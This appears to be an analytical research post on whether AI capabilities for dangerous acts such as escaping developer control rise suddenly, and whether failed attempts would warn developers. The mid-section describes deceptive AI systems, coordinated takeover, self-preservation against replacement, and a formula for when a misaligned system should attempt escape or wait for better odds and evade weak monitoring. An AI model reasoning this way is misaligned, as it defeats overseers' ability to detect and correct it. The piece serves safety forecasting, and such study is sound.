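*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks at the same question through the history of technology. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The group measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare, and the group had verified around five. It wasn't persuaded by any argument that AGI would be an exception, though it called the question open.

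AI Impacts' count leaves out measures that go from zero to something, because every measure that starts at zero does this once. The success rate on a task where every step must go right is one such measure. AI Impacts replies that an important new measure nearly always belongs to a broader one with a longer history. For example, the number of networks that AI agents have taken over on their own might jump from none to many while the cost of breaking into a network by any means falls gradually.

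AI Impacts also considers two arguments for jumps that closely resemble the problem of conjunctive tasks. The first is that steady improvement can cross a threshold where the payoff jumps. Boats can improve continuously, yet at some point a new boat can reach the next island when the previous one couldn't. AI Impacts answers that people put more effort into improvements that pay off more. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets went faster than 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, and buyers would pay correspondingly more, so the value for money would hardly jump. The group says its answer is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

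The speed of the bullet may still have jumped, as AI Impacts briefly mentions, even though the buyer gets roughly what he paid for. This matters for safety because the danger to the person he shoots at depends on the bullet's speed, not its price. Similarly, heavy investment could keep the economic return on AI systems smooth and still produce a sudden change in what those systems can do to a network.

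The second argument is about uneven skills. A self-driving car has to be good enough at everything before anyone lets it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. AI Impacts answers that people rarely wait for a complete replacement. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so navigation won't suddenly improve when cars drive themselves. But this doesn't work for every skill, since a person at the wheel can't use the fast reactions of a computer that drives badly.

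### Harms nobody is trying to cause

These replies apply well to some dangerous tasks. Criminals and governments want to break into networks, so they have reason to use a system that can do half the job and have a person do the rest. Security companies want the same abilities for defence. Systems with partial ability should therefore cause some damage, or at least attract attention, before any system can carry out a whole attack alone. Even for these tasks that isn't guaranteed, as AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy shows.

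They fit much less well when nobody wants the outcome. No company earns more because its system can just barely escape from its servers, so there is no reason to make the investments that would smooth progress towards that threshold. AI Impacts excludes measures that nobody is trying to do well on in a footnote. Its example is the number of eight-foot unicorns made of marshmallow, which could rise suddenly if a rich person took an interest.

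The reply about uneven skills is also weaker here. An attacker who is good at persuasion can make up for an AI tool that isn't, but a system acting against its developer needs every skill itself unless it can get help by deceiving or paying someone. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, it may be far better than people at several of the others, so the first system able to escape could be very capable.

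Companies pay for better planning, programming and persuasion, so Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect visible progress in each of these skills. It only partly covers situational awareness, because a useful agent has to understand the computer system it is working in, but few customers need it to know whether someone is testing it. The continuity argument therefore holds for most of the separate skills but has little bearing on their combination. It gives reason to expect that people will see a system run a slightly shorter software project before a longer one, but not that they will see an escape attempt narrowly fail before one succeeds.

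Evaluators can supply some of the missing effort by telling a model to attempt the dangerous task in a simulation. This reveals weak results even though no market rewards them. But someone has to decide to build the test, and the builders have to guess what the task involves.

### What a forecast would need

To predict success on a task that requires getting every component right, a forecaster needs to know the components. Son and colleagues knew the components of their task because they wrote the program that generated the questions. AISI could list the 32 steps of The Last Ones, but not those of Zero Energy, where it had planted no route and the models had to find one.

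The forecaster also has to measure the components early and precisely, especially the weakest one. On a task of 100 equal steps, a per-step success rate of 0.97 means that about 5% of attempts succeed, while 0.98 means about 13%. Overestimating the per-step rate by one percentage point can therefore nearly triple the forecast, and an estimate from a small set of test questions can easily be off by that much.

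Finally, forecasters need a known rule for predicting complete success from component scores. The product rule works where its assumptions hold. Hu and colleagues used another rule, which worked on programming problems but failed on at least five of their eight pattern tasks. They could discover the failure only because they had enough rare successes to compare with the formula. If no system has succeeded even once in many thousands of attempts, a forecaster can choose a rule but has no complete successes to check it against.

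## The case that failed attempts will give warning

A developer may have failed attempts to study before any attempt fully succeeds. If an AI system succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time and keeps trying, it will fail 99 times on average before its first success. A developer who noticed even a few of those failures would know what the system was attempting and could step in before it succeeded. This argument doesn't depend on success rates rising smoothly or on anyone forecasting them.

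### Counting the failures

Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and E the average number of failures before the first success. With probability s the first attempt succeeds and there are no failures. Otherwise the system has failed once and is back where it started, with E more failures to expect. So

E = (1 − s)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − s)/s

At a success rate of 1%, an average of 99 failures come before the first success. The average is 9 failures at 10% and 1 at 50%. The actual number depends a lot on luck. Even at 1%, there is roughly a one in ten chance that a success comes within the first ten attempts.

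The formula assumes that s never changes. If the system improves between attempts, so that its chances are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, then

E = (1 − s₁) + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) + …

where each term is the chance that every attempt so far has failed. A system that starts at 1% and gains one percentage point with each attempt fails about 11 times before it succeeds. If its chances double with each attempt, it fails about 5 times.

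The number of failures before the first success depends on how many attempts are made while success is unlikely. Suppose a task has 100 equal steps, and three successive models have per-step success rates of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Their chances of finishing are about 0.003%, 0.6% and 37%. If each of the first two models makes ten attempts before the next replaces it, there are about 21 failures on average before the first success. If each makes only one attempt, the average is between three and four, even though ability rises just as steeply.

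Failures work as a warning only if systems attempt the task while they are still likely to fail, and people see the failures and understand them. The formula does not guarantee any of these conditions.

### Shah and Hubinger on deception

Commenters debated these conditions at length under Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post written when GPT-3 was the standard example of a language model. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, expects the first very advanced AI systems to be much alike. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its developer can run many copies, and most other organisations will pay for access or imitate what worked. The systems would then probably also be alike in whether they share their developers' aims. If one had concealed different aims throughout its training, the others would have too, and they could all turn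 on people at once. He therefore expects that, by default, there will be no warning of this kind of deception.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this requires a jump. The systems, taken together, would have to go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover, and he thinks the usual arguments against sudden jumps apply to groups of systems as well as to single ones. He also listed several ways a warning could come:

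- A very incompetent system might do something bad that makes it clear that abler ones built the same way would deceive people.
- A deceptive system might bungle its plan.
- A competent one that is about to lose its place to a newer model might gamble on a plan it knows is unlikely to work.
- A person, or another AI system, might demonstrate convincingly that a system is deceptive.

In his view, similarity between systems makes only a demonstration by another AI system less likely.

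Shah was thinking mainly of smaller harmful acts that succeed, such as an AI system deceiving a chief executive into handing over the company's money, rather than of failed takeovers. The product rule gives some support for expecting these acts first, since harms that take only a few steps should become possible before those that take many. Unlike the argument about 99 failures, this one doesn't require any attempt to fail.

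Shah put rough probabilities on each level of warning:

| Level of warning | One of Shah's examples | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | An assistant claims not to know how to use a scheduling tool because it prefers email | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | A system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | A system blows up a building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
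| Failed takeover | A system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

Shah assumed that abilities would not jump, and that the problem would still be unsolved when systems capable of deliberately causing that much damage were doing a significant amount of work. He called the specific examples somewhat implausible, and these are one researcher's guesses from several years ago. The last row still matters for the argument about failures, because even Shah, who expects plenty of warning, thinks people probably won't see a failed attempt at the worst act.

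Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly about what counts as a warning. Hubinger used the word only for cases where a model already in use causes obvious harm in the real world. If a deceptive model were too incompetent to hide its deception, he expected its developer to find out during training and never release it. Shah counted that discovery as a warning. He even counted a well-known case in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to collect points instead of finishing the race, which showed how badly a poorly chosen reward can go wrong.

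A third participant distinguished strong warnings, such as a failed takeover, from weak ones, and expected the weak ones to make institutions only moderately more cautious. Shah's broad definition is more useful to an engineer who wants to find out why a model deceives people, since a failure in the laboratory can be as informative as one outside it and hurts nobody. It is less clear that laboratory failures will persuade anyone else to act. Hubinger compared the difference between laboratory and real-world failures to that between studying reactor meltdowns in a lab and having Chernobyl as an example.

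### Why a system might try too early

A system can be excellent at programming but poor at judging how people will react or how likely it is to succeed. Such a system may attempt things it can't do. Today's models have uneven abilities of this kind, which is one of the better reasons to expect clumsy attempts.

Overconfidence matters more when there are many different systems, because the first attempt comes from whichever one most overrates its chances. Suppose 2% of systems are overconfident enough to try something hopeless. If systems err independently, the chance that at least one tries is 18% with ten systems and 87% with a hundred. But copies of one model will tend to make the same misjudgement, and if the hundred systems are identical, the chance could be as low as 2%. Hubinger's claim that advanced systems will be alike therefore weakens this argument too, even if the systems never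 coordinate.

Some agents may attempt something harmful without weighing their odds of success. An agent might break into a computer because that looked like the quickest way to finish its assigned work. It has no reason to wait for a better moment, and if it doesn't realize that anyone would object, it has no reason to hide what it did. Such failures should be common and fairly easy to find. They give good warning about careless agents, but less about a system that deliberately conceals its aims.

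### Why a system might wait

The third participant in the debate gave the analogy of a ship's captain who suspects his crew will mutiny. Sailors who mean to mutiny keep quiet until enough of them are ready to win, so the captain may see no failed mutiny before a successful one, even though the crew's anger and strength have grown gradually.

On this view, what matters is a system's ability to carry out the act, to deceive people, and to know whether an attempt would succeed. If the last two develop first, the first attempt can succeed, even when all three improve smoothly. Failures are also a less reliable warning because situational awareness can be one of the skills the dangerous act requires. Improving it then both raises the chance that an attempt succeeds and helps the system recognise attempts that would fail. A system that waits until its chance of success is 50% will fail once on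 average before it succeeds. If it waits until the chance is 90%, its first attempt will succeed nine times in ten.

Shah objected that the same reasoning, applied to people, would wrongly predict that they wait to deceive others until they can take over the world. People lie and steal for smaller gains, and everyone knows it. The other participant answered that humans are numerous and varied, and that AI systems would be like this only if development were slow and produced many different systems. Shah thought humans were, if anything, more alike than AI systems would be, since developers train different systems for very different tasks.

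He accepted that the mutiny case was plausible for takeovers. The remaining dispute is whether a system would also hold back from smaller harms. It would have some reason to, because a chief executive who discovered the fraud would try to recover the money and probably shut the system down.

### Acting before a replacement arrives

A system that waits for better odds may never get them, because developers regularly retrain and replace their models. Shah's example of a system that gambles before it is replaced relies on this.

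Suppose a system has a chance s₀ of succeeding if it acts now and a higher chance s₁ if it acts later, and that q is the probability that it will still be running by then. Count success as worth 1 to the system, and both a failed attempt and being replaced as worth 0. Acting now is better if

s₀ > q × s₁

If a system's chance of success is 1% now and 50% later, it should act early only if it has less than a 2% chance of avoiding replacement until then. If its chance of success is 20% now and 50% later, it should act early whenever its chance of avoiding replacement is below 40%. A system that might be replaced therefore has good reason to act at moderate odds, but it has reason to act at very low odds only if replacement is nearly certain.

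The comparison changes if the replacement might want the same things. Let h be the probability that it does, and suppose that it would also succeed with probability s₁. Waiting is then worth

q × s₁ + (1 − q) × h × s₁

A system might have a 10% chance of succeeding now and a 50% chance later, but only a 10% chance of surviving until then. If h is zero, waiting gives it a 5% chance of success, less than the 10% it has now, so it should act. Once h is above about 11%, it should wait.

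Hubinger gives several reasons to think h could be high. Developers may build a new model by further training an old one, which he expects to leave most of its aims in place. They may use the old model to help build the new one, and a deceptive model could influence that work. Even a model trained from scratch may end up with similar aims if the training process is the same. Shah didn't see why misaligned systems would have the same misaligned goals, even if they were coherent enough to pursue goals at all. How much warning to expect depends heavily on which of them is right, and we can't determine that from the arithmetic.

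A system may also never try. If it values carrying on with its ordinary work, and a failed attempt would end that work, then a 1% chance of success is worth taking only if it values success more than 100 times as much as carrying on. A system that cared about little except its forbidden goal might accept that gamble, but most others would not unless they misjudged their chances.

The 99 failures in the original argument are therefore most likely to come from systems that are overconfident or don't calculate their odds. A careful system facing replacement might act on a 20% chance of success, which would mean an average of four failures before its first success if it could keep trying. But it may get only one attempt, since its developer will probably shut it down after the first failure the developer notices.

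### How many failures people need to see

A developer doesn't have to recognise every failure. Let v be the share of failures that someone recognises for what they are. Each attempt then ends in a success, a recognised failure or an unnoticed one, and an unnoticed failure leaves everyone where they were. The chance that a recognised failure comes before the first success is

v(1 − s) / (s + v(1 − s))

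If people recognise one failure in twenty, the results are:

| Success rate per attempt | Average failures before first success | Chance of a recognised failure first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 98% |
| 1% | 99 | 83% |
| 10% | 9 | 31% |
| 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.6% |

Poor monitoring is good enough when attempts are very unlikely to succeed, but it gives almost no protection against a system that waits until it is likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, raising v, the chance that a failed attempt is noticed, from 5% to 50% would increase the chance of warning from 31% to 82%.

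The table assumes that failures are equally easy to recognise at every level of ability, which is probably wrong. On a task of 100 steps, a model with a per-step success rate of 0.9 completes only 9 steps, on average, before its first error. Nine steps into an intrusion, it may have done little more than look around a network, which an engineer could easily mistake for ordinary work or a malfunction. At a per-step rate of 0.99, the average failed attempt gets through about 41 steps and is much easier to identify as an attack. The weakest models may therefore fail most often but in the least recognisable ways. A very capable system, meanwhile, may be able to conceal its failures. Shah doubts that every deceptive system would be good at this, and if he is right, there should be a period in which systems get far enough for their attempts to be recognised but are not yet skilful enough to hide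 them.

### Whether people would act on the warning

Even a failure that someone recognizes may change little. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall people arguing, around 2010, that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI system lying to its creators or trying to escape. They say that both have since happened in laboratory tests, along with attempts at blackmail, and that the response has been "more or less, a collective shrug".

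They think this is partly because each warning arrived "in the least worrying way possible". The systems tried to escape only a small fraction of the time, in contrived scenarios, and may have been playing a role. They expect each slightly better attempt to seem like old news, which they call the Lemoine effect. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, says that early instances are so small and unimpressive that researchers become "inoculated against concern", and that there may never be a single event alarming enough to change everyone's mind.

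The effect would be especially harmful on tasks that need every step to go right. Someone who has watched 99 attempts fail might reasonably put the chance that the next one succeeds at about 1%. If the next attempt comes from a better model on the steep part of the curve, the true chance could be 37%. A long run of failures can therefore lead people to underestimate the risk from a better model.

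Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with the COVID pandemic. They take no side on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which researchers still debate, but they think that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses. They write that such research was still largely unrestricted as of August 2025. The comparison shows that a disaster can kill millions without producing the reform that experts had already asked for. It is weaker evidence about failed attempts by AI systems, because a developer with good records can often establish what its own system did, whereas the origin of the pandemic remains uncertain.

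Knowing what went wrong is still not enough to fix it. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't do anything comparable, because nobody understands in detail what happens inside a model. Instead, a company retrains the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. If this teaches the model only to avoid the failures that people noticed, the problem remains but the developer no longer gets a warning of it. Retraining might also remove the cause, but the developer can't tell which has happened from a drop in visible failures.

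Shah is more hopeful about how people respond. He thinks politicians will act if experts agree and can explain simply what might go wrong, and that failures caught during training could help produce that agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves, so experts will never agree on what any single observation means. Both views could be right if agreement comes from many reproducible failures rather than one dramatic event. But reaching agreement this way takes time, and only a model generation or two may separate the first recognisable failures from the first success.

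The claim that people ignore warnings also has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing in 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and they accept that a shock can lead to action. They point out that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, provided that people in government had prepared beforehand.

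## How steeply success rises when several skills are combined

All sides of this dispute accept that success can rise steeply on a task that needs many things to go right. How steep the rise looks depends on what is plotted on the horizontal axis. A simple way to compare cases is to measure the distance along that axis between the points where a system succeeds on 5% and 50% of attempts.

### The same rise on two axes

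On a task of n equal steps, the product rule gives a success rate of pⁿ. Success is 5% when p is the nth root of 0.05, and 50% when p is the nth root of 0.5. For large n, the distance between those two values of p is roughly

(ln 20 − ln 2) / n = ln 10 / n ≈ 2.3 / n

Ten times as many steps therefore make the interval about a tenth as wide. With 100 steps, the whole rise happens as the per-step success rate p goes from 97.0% to 99.3%, so it looks nearly vertical on a graph of success against p.

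But p can't go above 1, so on a long task everything has to happen in a sliver just below the ceiling. The error rate, 1 − p, has no such problem, because it can keep halving indefinitely. When it is small, it is close to −ln p, which equals ln(1/s)/n at a success rate of s. That makes it about (ln 20)/n at 5% success and (ln 2)/n at 50%. The n cancels when we divide one by the other, leaving a ratio of about 4.3. On an axis that shows the logarithm of the error rate, the interval tends to a fixed width:

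ln(ln 20 / ln 2) = 1.46

| Steps | Per-step success at 5% and at 50% overall | Gap in percentage points | Factor by which errors must fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% and 50% | 45 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 74.1% and 93.3% | 19 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 97.0% and 99.3% | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.70% and 99.93% | 0.23 | 4.3 |

Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% takes slightly more than two halvings of the error rate per step, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

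It is better to plot success against a measure that improves steadily. If each new model removes a similar proportion of the remaining errors, the logarithm of the error rate is the natural choice. The formula from Sinha and colleagues for the feasible length of a task supports this, since doubling the length at regular intervals means roughly halving the per-step error rate each time. If success is plotted against p instead, a longer task produces a sharper jump, although the developer has the same amount of work to do.

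### Several equal skills

A task that needs three different skills is harder to treat this way, because a skill can start close to zero, where its error rate hardly changes. A logistic curve covers both ends:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the skill's level in logits, the logarithm of the odds of success. At x = 0 the odds are even, and each further logit multiplies them by about 2.7. A logistic curve is a reasonable guess for a skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits one to each benchmark (a standard test for models) to relate a model's expected score to its general capability.

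Suppose a task needs k independent skills, all at the same level and improving together. Its success rate is p^k, and the rise looks like this:

| Skills needed | Level of each skill at 50% success (logits) | Distance from 5% to 50% | Distance from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.94 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.89 | 3.54 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 1.58 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 4.97 | 1.48 | 2.33 |
| Limit | no limit | 1.46 | 2.30 |

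Requiring more skills mainly delays success. It also narrows the 5% to 50% interval, but can at most halve it. The limit is the same 1.46 logits as before, because near the ceiling each one-logit gain cuts the error rate by a fixed proportion. The second column changes far more. For the task to succeed half the time, each skill must be 79% reliable if there are three skills, 93% if there are ten, and 99.3% if there are a hundred.

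Combining skills shortens the period of rare successes most, as the last column shows. An evaluator who can detect one success in a thousand attempts gets 6.91 logits of warning before a one-skill task reaches 50%, but only 3.54 before a three-skill task does. A small gain in one logistic skill raises the logarithm of overall success by 1 − p per logit, where p is that skill's success rate. While all three skills are weak, each contributes nearly a full unit, so overall success grows almost three times as fast, proportionally, as any one skill. These contributions shrink toward zero as the skills near 100%. However many skills are combined, though, the approach from 0.1% to 50% remains at least about a third as long as for a single skill.

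The steepness of each skill's own curve can easily matter more than the number of skills combined. Epoch AI notes that on some benchmarks a small gain in capability raises scores a lot, while on others scores rise gradually over a wide range of capability. If one skill's curve is three times as steep as another's, its success rate rises from 5% to 50% over a third of the range of general capability that the other needs. Adding more skills can't narrow the range that much, however many are added.

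### One skill behind the others

Real skills are rarely equally strong. In the earlier example, planning, situational awareness and persuasion might all gain logits at the same rate, with persuasion staying a fixed number of logits behind the other two.

| How far persuasion is behind (logits) | Distance from 5% to 50% success | Persuasion's own success rate at 50% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89 | 79% |
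| 3 | 2.34 | 54% |
| 5 | 2.76 | 51% |

A lagging skill makes the rise gentler. By the time persuasion is good enough to matter, the other two skills are so close to their ceilings that overall success depends almost entirely on persuasion, the bottleneck skill. The curve for the whole task therefore approaches the curve for persuasion alone, which has an interval of 2.94.

This changes how we should read the example near the start, in which planning and situational awareness were at 95% and persuasion went from 2% to 80% in one generation. Overall success rose fortyfold, but so did persuasion, whose odds went from 49 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, a gain of 5.3 logits. The jump in overall success came from the jump we assumed in persuasion, not from multiplying the skills together.

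A jump in success on such a task therefore requires the bottleneck skill to arrive quickly. This could happen if a developer found a new way to train that skill, or if its curve was unusually steep. A person could also supply the skill. If a human accomplice did the persuading and never failed, success would rise from under 2% to 90% at once, without any improvement in the model. The only warning from testing the model alone would be that the other two skills were already strong.

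### Steps that improve at different speeds

The skills in these examples improve at the same rate. Hu and colleagues proved a theorem about reasoning steps that don't. Suppose step i succeeds at the rate

pᵢ = e^(−cᵢN^(−αᵢ))

This is their forecasting formula, but each step has its own difficulty cᵢ and speed of improvement αᵢ. N is still the number of parameters. Each step's loss is −ln(pᵢ), and these losses add up to the loss on the whole task. On the logarithmic axes that Hu and colleagues use for forecasts, the loss on a single step follows a straight line. The total loss on several steps with different speeds falls fast at first and then flattens, which they call sub-scaling growth.

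It helps to look at the slope. At any model size, the slope is an average of the speeds αᵢ, weighted by how much of the remaining loss each step accounts for. Fast-improving steps soon account for very little of it, so the average drifts towards the slowest step. (The rate at which the line bends equals the weighted variance of the speeds, and since a variance can't be negative, the line can never bend the other way.)

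In a made-up task with two steps, each tenfold increase in model size cuts the loss to a tenth on the faster-improving step and to half on the slower-improving one.

| Model size | Loss on fast step | Loss on slow step | Success | Forecast from the first two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.09% | |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 22% | |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 58% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 77% | 93% |

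A forecaster who extended the line from the two smallest models would overestimate the larger ones, which is safer than underestimating them. So the theorem counts against the idea that performance on tasks with many steps will exceed forecasts, as long as performance on each step follows its own trend.

The rise can still look sudden. In the table, success goes from almost nothing to 22% in one scale-up, which most people would call a jump. Hu and colleagues say that all the types of curve they distinguish resemble exponential growth when success first becomes noticeable.

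Their next theorem gives the opposite result. It applies when a model contains several internal mechanisms that can each solve the task alone, and the best of them determines its success rate. The graph then follows whichever of several straight lines is lowest, so it gets steeper as models grow. Hu and colleagues warn that a curve fitted to early progress may miss a stronger mechanism that nobody has yet observed.

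Progress slows relative to the early trend when a task requires every one of several things, but it can speed up when there are several ways to do one thing. In a real intrusion, an attacker has to get through every stage but may have many ways through each. If a model surprises its testers, as happened with Zero Energy, the cause could well be a new way past one stage rather than the number of stages.

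### Skills that succeed and fail together

The product rule's assumption of independence is often wrong within a single attempt. An agent that misunderstands where it is running will probably also plan badly and try to persuade the wrong person.

A simple model shows what this does. Suppose that on a share c of attempts the three skills all succeed or all fail together, and that on the rest they are independent. Each skill alone still succeeds with probability p, and the chance that all three succeed is

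cp + (1 − c)p³

| Share of attempts on which the skills move together | Success when each skill is at 10% | Distance from 5% to 50% (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.89 |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 2.46 |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 2.97 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.94 |

Even a modest positive correlation makes the first successes come earlier. When c is 0.2, a system whose skills are each at 10% succeeds about 20 times as often as the product rule predicts. Success also rises more gradually, and at c = 0.5 it rises as gradually as for a single skill. Defenders would face the danger sooner, but they would have more time to notice it while successes were still occasional.

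Negative correlation makes the rise steeper. An agent with a fixed budget of time, for example, might do worse at persuasion whenever it spends longer on planning. In the most extreme case, the success rate is zero until each skill reaches 67%. Above that, no attempt fails on more than one skill, and the success rate is 3p − 2, which goes from 5% to 50% as each skill improves by 0.84 logits. Combining skills does produce a jump here, but this requires failures on different skills to fall systematically on different attempts.

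### Whether better models are better at everything

Skills can also vary together from one model to the next, which affects the curve differently from correlation within an attempt, which makes the rise gentler. The width of the rise is 1.89 if planning, situational awareness and persuasion stay equal to one another as models improve, and it moves towards 2.94 if one of them trails. Correlation between models can therefore go with a steeper rise. Benchmark scores are evidence only about correlation between models.

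Models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared those scores across 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, reports an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests given to 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

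Much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that some of its data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Predicting whether the next model will be better at persuasion as well as planning requires comparing models released close together.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and found that scores on different benchmarks were less correlated among recent models. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from the year after March 2023, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. The earlier group had eight models and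 the later group four, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the overall pattern. A single deep ability may lift all the others when it improves, or the abilities may be separate and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Either would produce similar scores. The post slightly favours separate abilities because, after removing general capability, it found a small leftover pattern that was only borderline significant. Anthropic's Claude models were good at acting as agents and comparatively weak at mathematics and vision, which fits what Anthropic was thought to be aiming for.

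If the skills in a dangerous combination all reflect one deep ability, a general index would forecast the lagging skill along with the rest. If they are separate abilities, a skill that nobody pays to develop could stay behind for years and then catch up quickly once somebody did.

A high correlation between skills also doesn't mean that they are equally strong. Persuasion could be three logits behind planning in every model, and ranking the models by either skill would still give the same order. To find the bottleneck, a forecaster needs to know each skill's level on the actual task.

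Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks large gaps between skills may last. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to determine whether two lines crossed once or twice. Toner expects progress to be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and where the system can get all the information it needs as text. She expects slower progress where an opponent is trying to make the system fail, or where the work is partly physical. She thinks people should pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

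In an attempt to escape a developer's control, much of the planning would involve software work, which is easy to check and therefore easy to train AI to do. Toner's list suggests that the bottleneck might be the people and security systems working against the agent, because such opposition is one of the conditions in which she expects AI to lag.

### What happened when learning stuck at the first failing link

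A lagging skill matters less if the system can improve it by practising. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) reports a long experiment in which practising didn't work. Coding agents, based first on GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra, tried to improve a simulated household robot's software by studying its failures. The main task took roughly fifteen steps and involved moving mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge. The robot had still never completed it after 123 rounds of improvement.

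Wang writes the chance of success as a product in which each step's rate is the chance that it succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. In this form the product rule is exact, whether or not the steps are independent. An improvement of Δp in one step then raises overall success by

(chance of reaching the step) × Δp × (chance of finishing after it)

Suppose the robot reaches a grasping step on 10% of attempts and, after a successful grasp, completes the remaining steps 30% of the time. Raising the grasp's success rate from 40% to 70% adds less than one percentage point to overall success. Because the robot rarely reaches this step, the agents also have few failed grasps to learn from and can hardly tell whether a change has helped.

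Wang calls the result frontier lock. More than half of the attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and almost none reached the fifth. Nearly all the accepted improvements therefore went into perception, the first step of each task. In round 118 the agents found a better way to grasp, which also worked in scenes they hadn't seen, but the robot completed no tasks in the next five rounds. In each of the last twenty rounds, the robot failed to find the top shelf in three of the four test scenes and failed to grasp in the fourth.

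A small vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, already had the missing skill. It correctly picked out the top shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. But the agents kept writing geometric rules to repair the robot's existing perception, because they couldn't directly switch to a different type of model. After a human suggested vision-language models, the agents installed some, but the robot's software never called them.

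Fixing the robot's search for the shelf would probably not have caused a sudden jump in success, even though the search looked like the only missing part, because the robot had rarely practised the later steps. When a system learns only by attempting the whole task, its later skills stay weak, so it has to master the steps one at a time.

Language models learn differently from the robot because their developers train them separately on programming, conversation and many other jobs. They can therefore become good at the later steps of a dangerous task before they can do the first. If they then learn the first step, they can already do the rest. Wang's experiment is evidence about the robot's kind of learning, but it is little evidence about a model that learns its component skills from other work. It was also one long run with no comparison group, in which humans repaired the testing system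 113 times, about twice for every change that the agents got accepted.

### Planning, situational awareness and persuasion in 2026

The usual evidence on planning is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On AISI's cyber tasks, for example, the time horizon has doubled every few months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a harder test, MirrorCode, built with METR, an organisation that measures time horizons. Models work alone for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs from scratch, including some that are tens of thousands of lines long. By early July the best model had scored 56%.

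These results cover much more than planning, since a model that rebuilds a program also has to write code, keep track of what it has done and use its tools properly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, argues that success on such tasks depends on the whole system around a model, not on any single component. A model with a long time horizon probably plans well enough for that type of work, but a short horizon doesn't show that poor planning was the cause.

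Most of the evidence on situational awareness concerns whether models can tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models often can. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from an earlier generation, spontaneously remarked in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases that it might be in a test. The two findings don't show how fast models are improving at this, because how often a model mentions a test is a poor guide to how often it recognises one.

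Situational awareness may itself be several skills. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. It also cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they would have otherwise. A system could therefore be excellent at noticing its circumstances and still not use that knowledge. Recognising tests is also only one part of situational awareness, which includes a system knowing what it is and where it is running.

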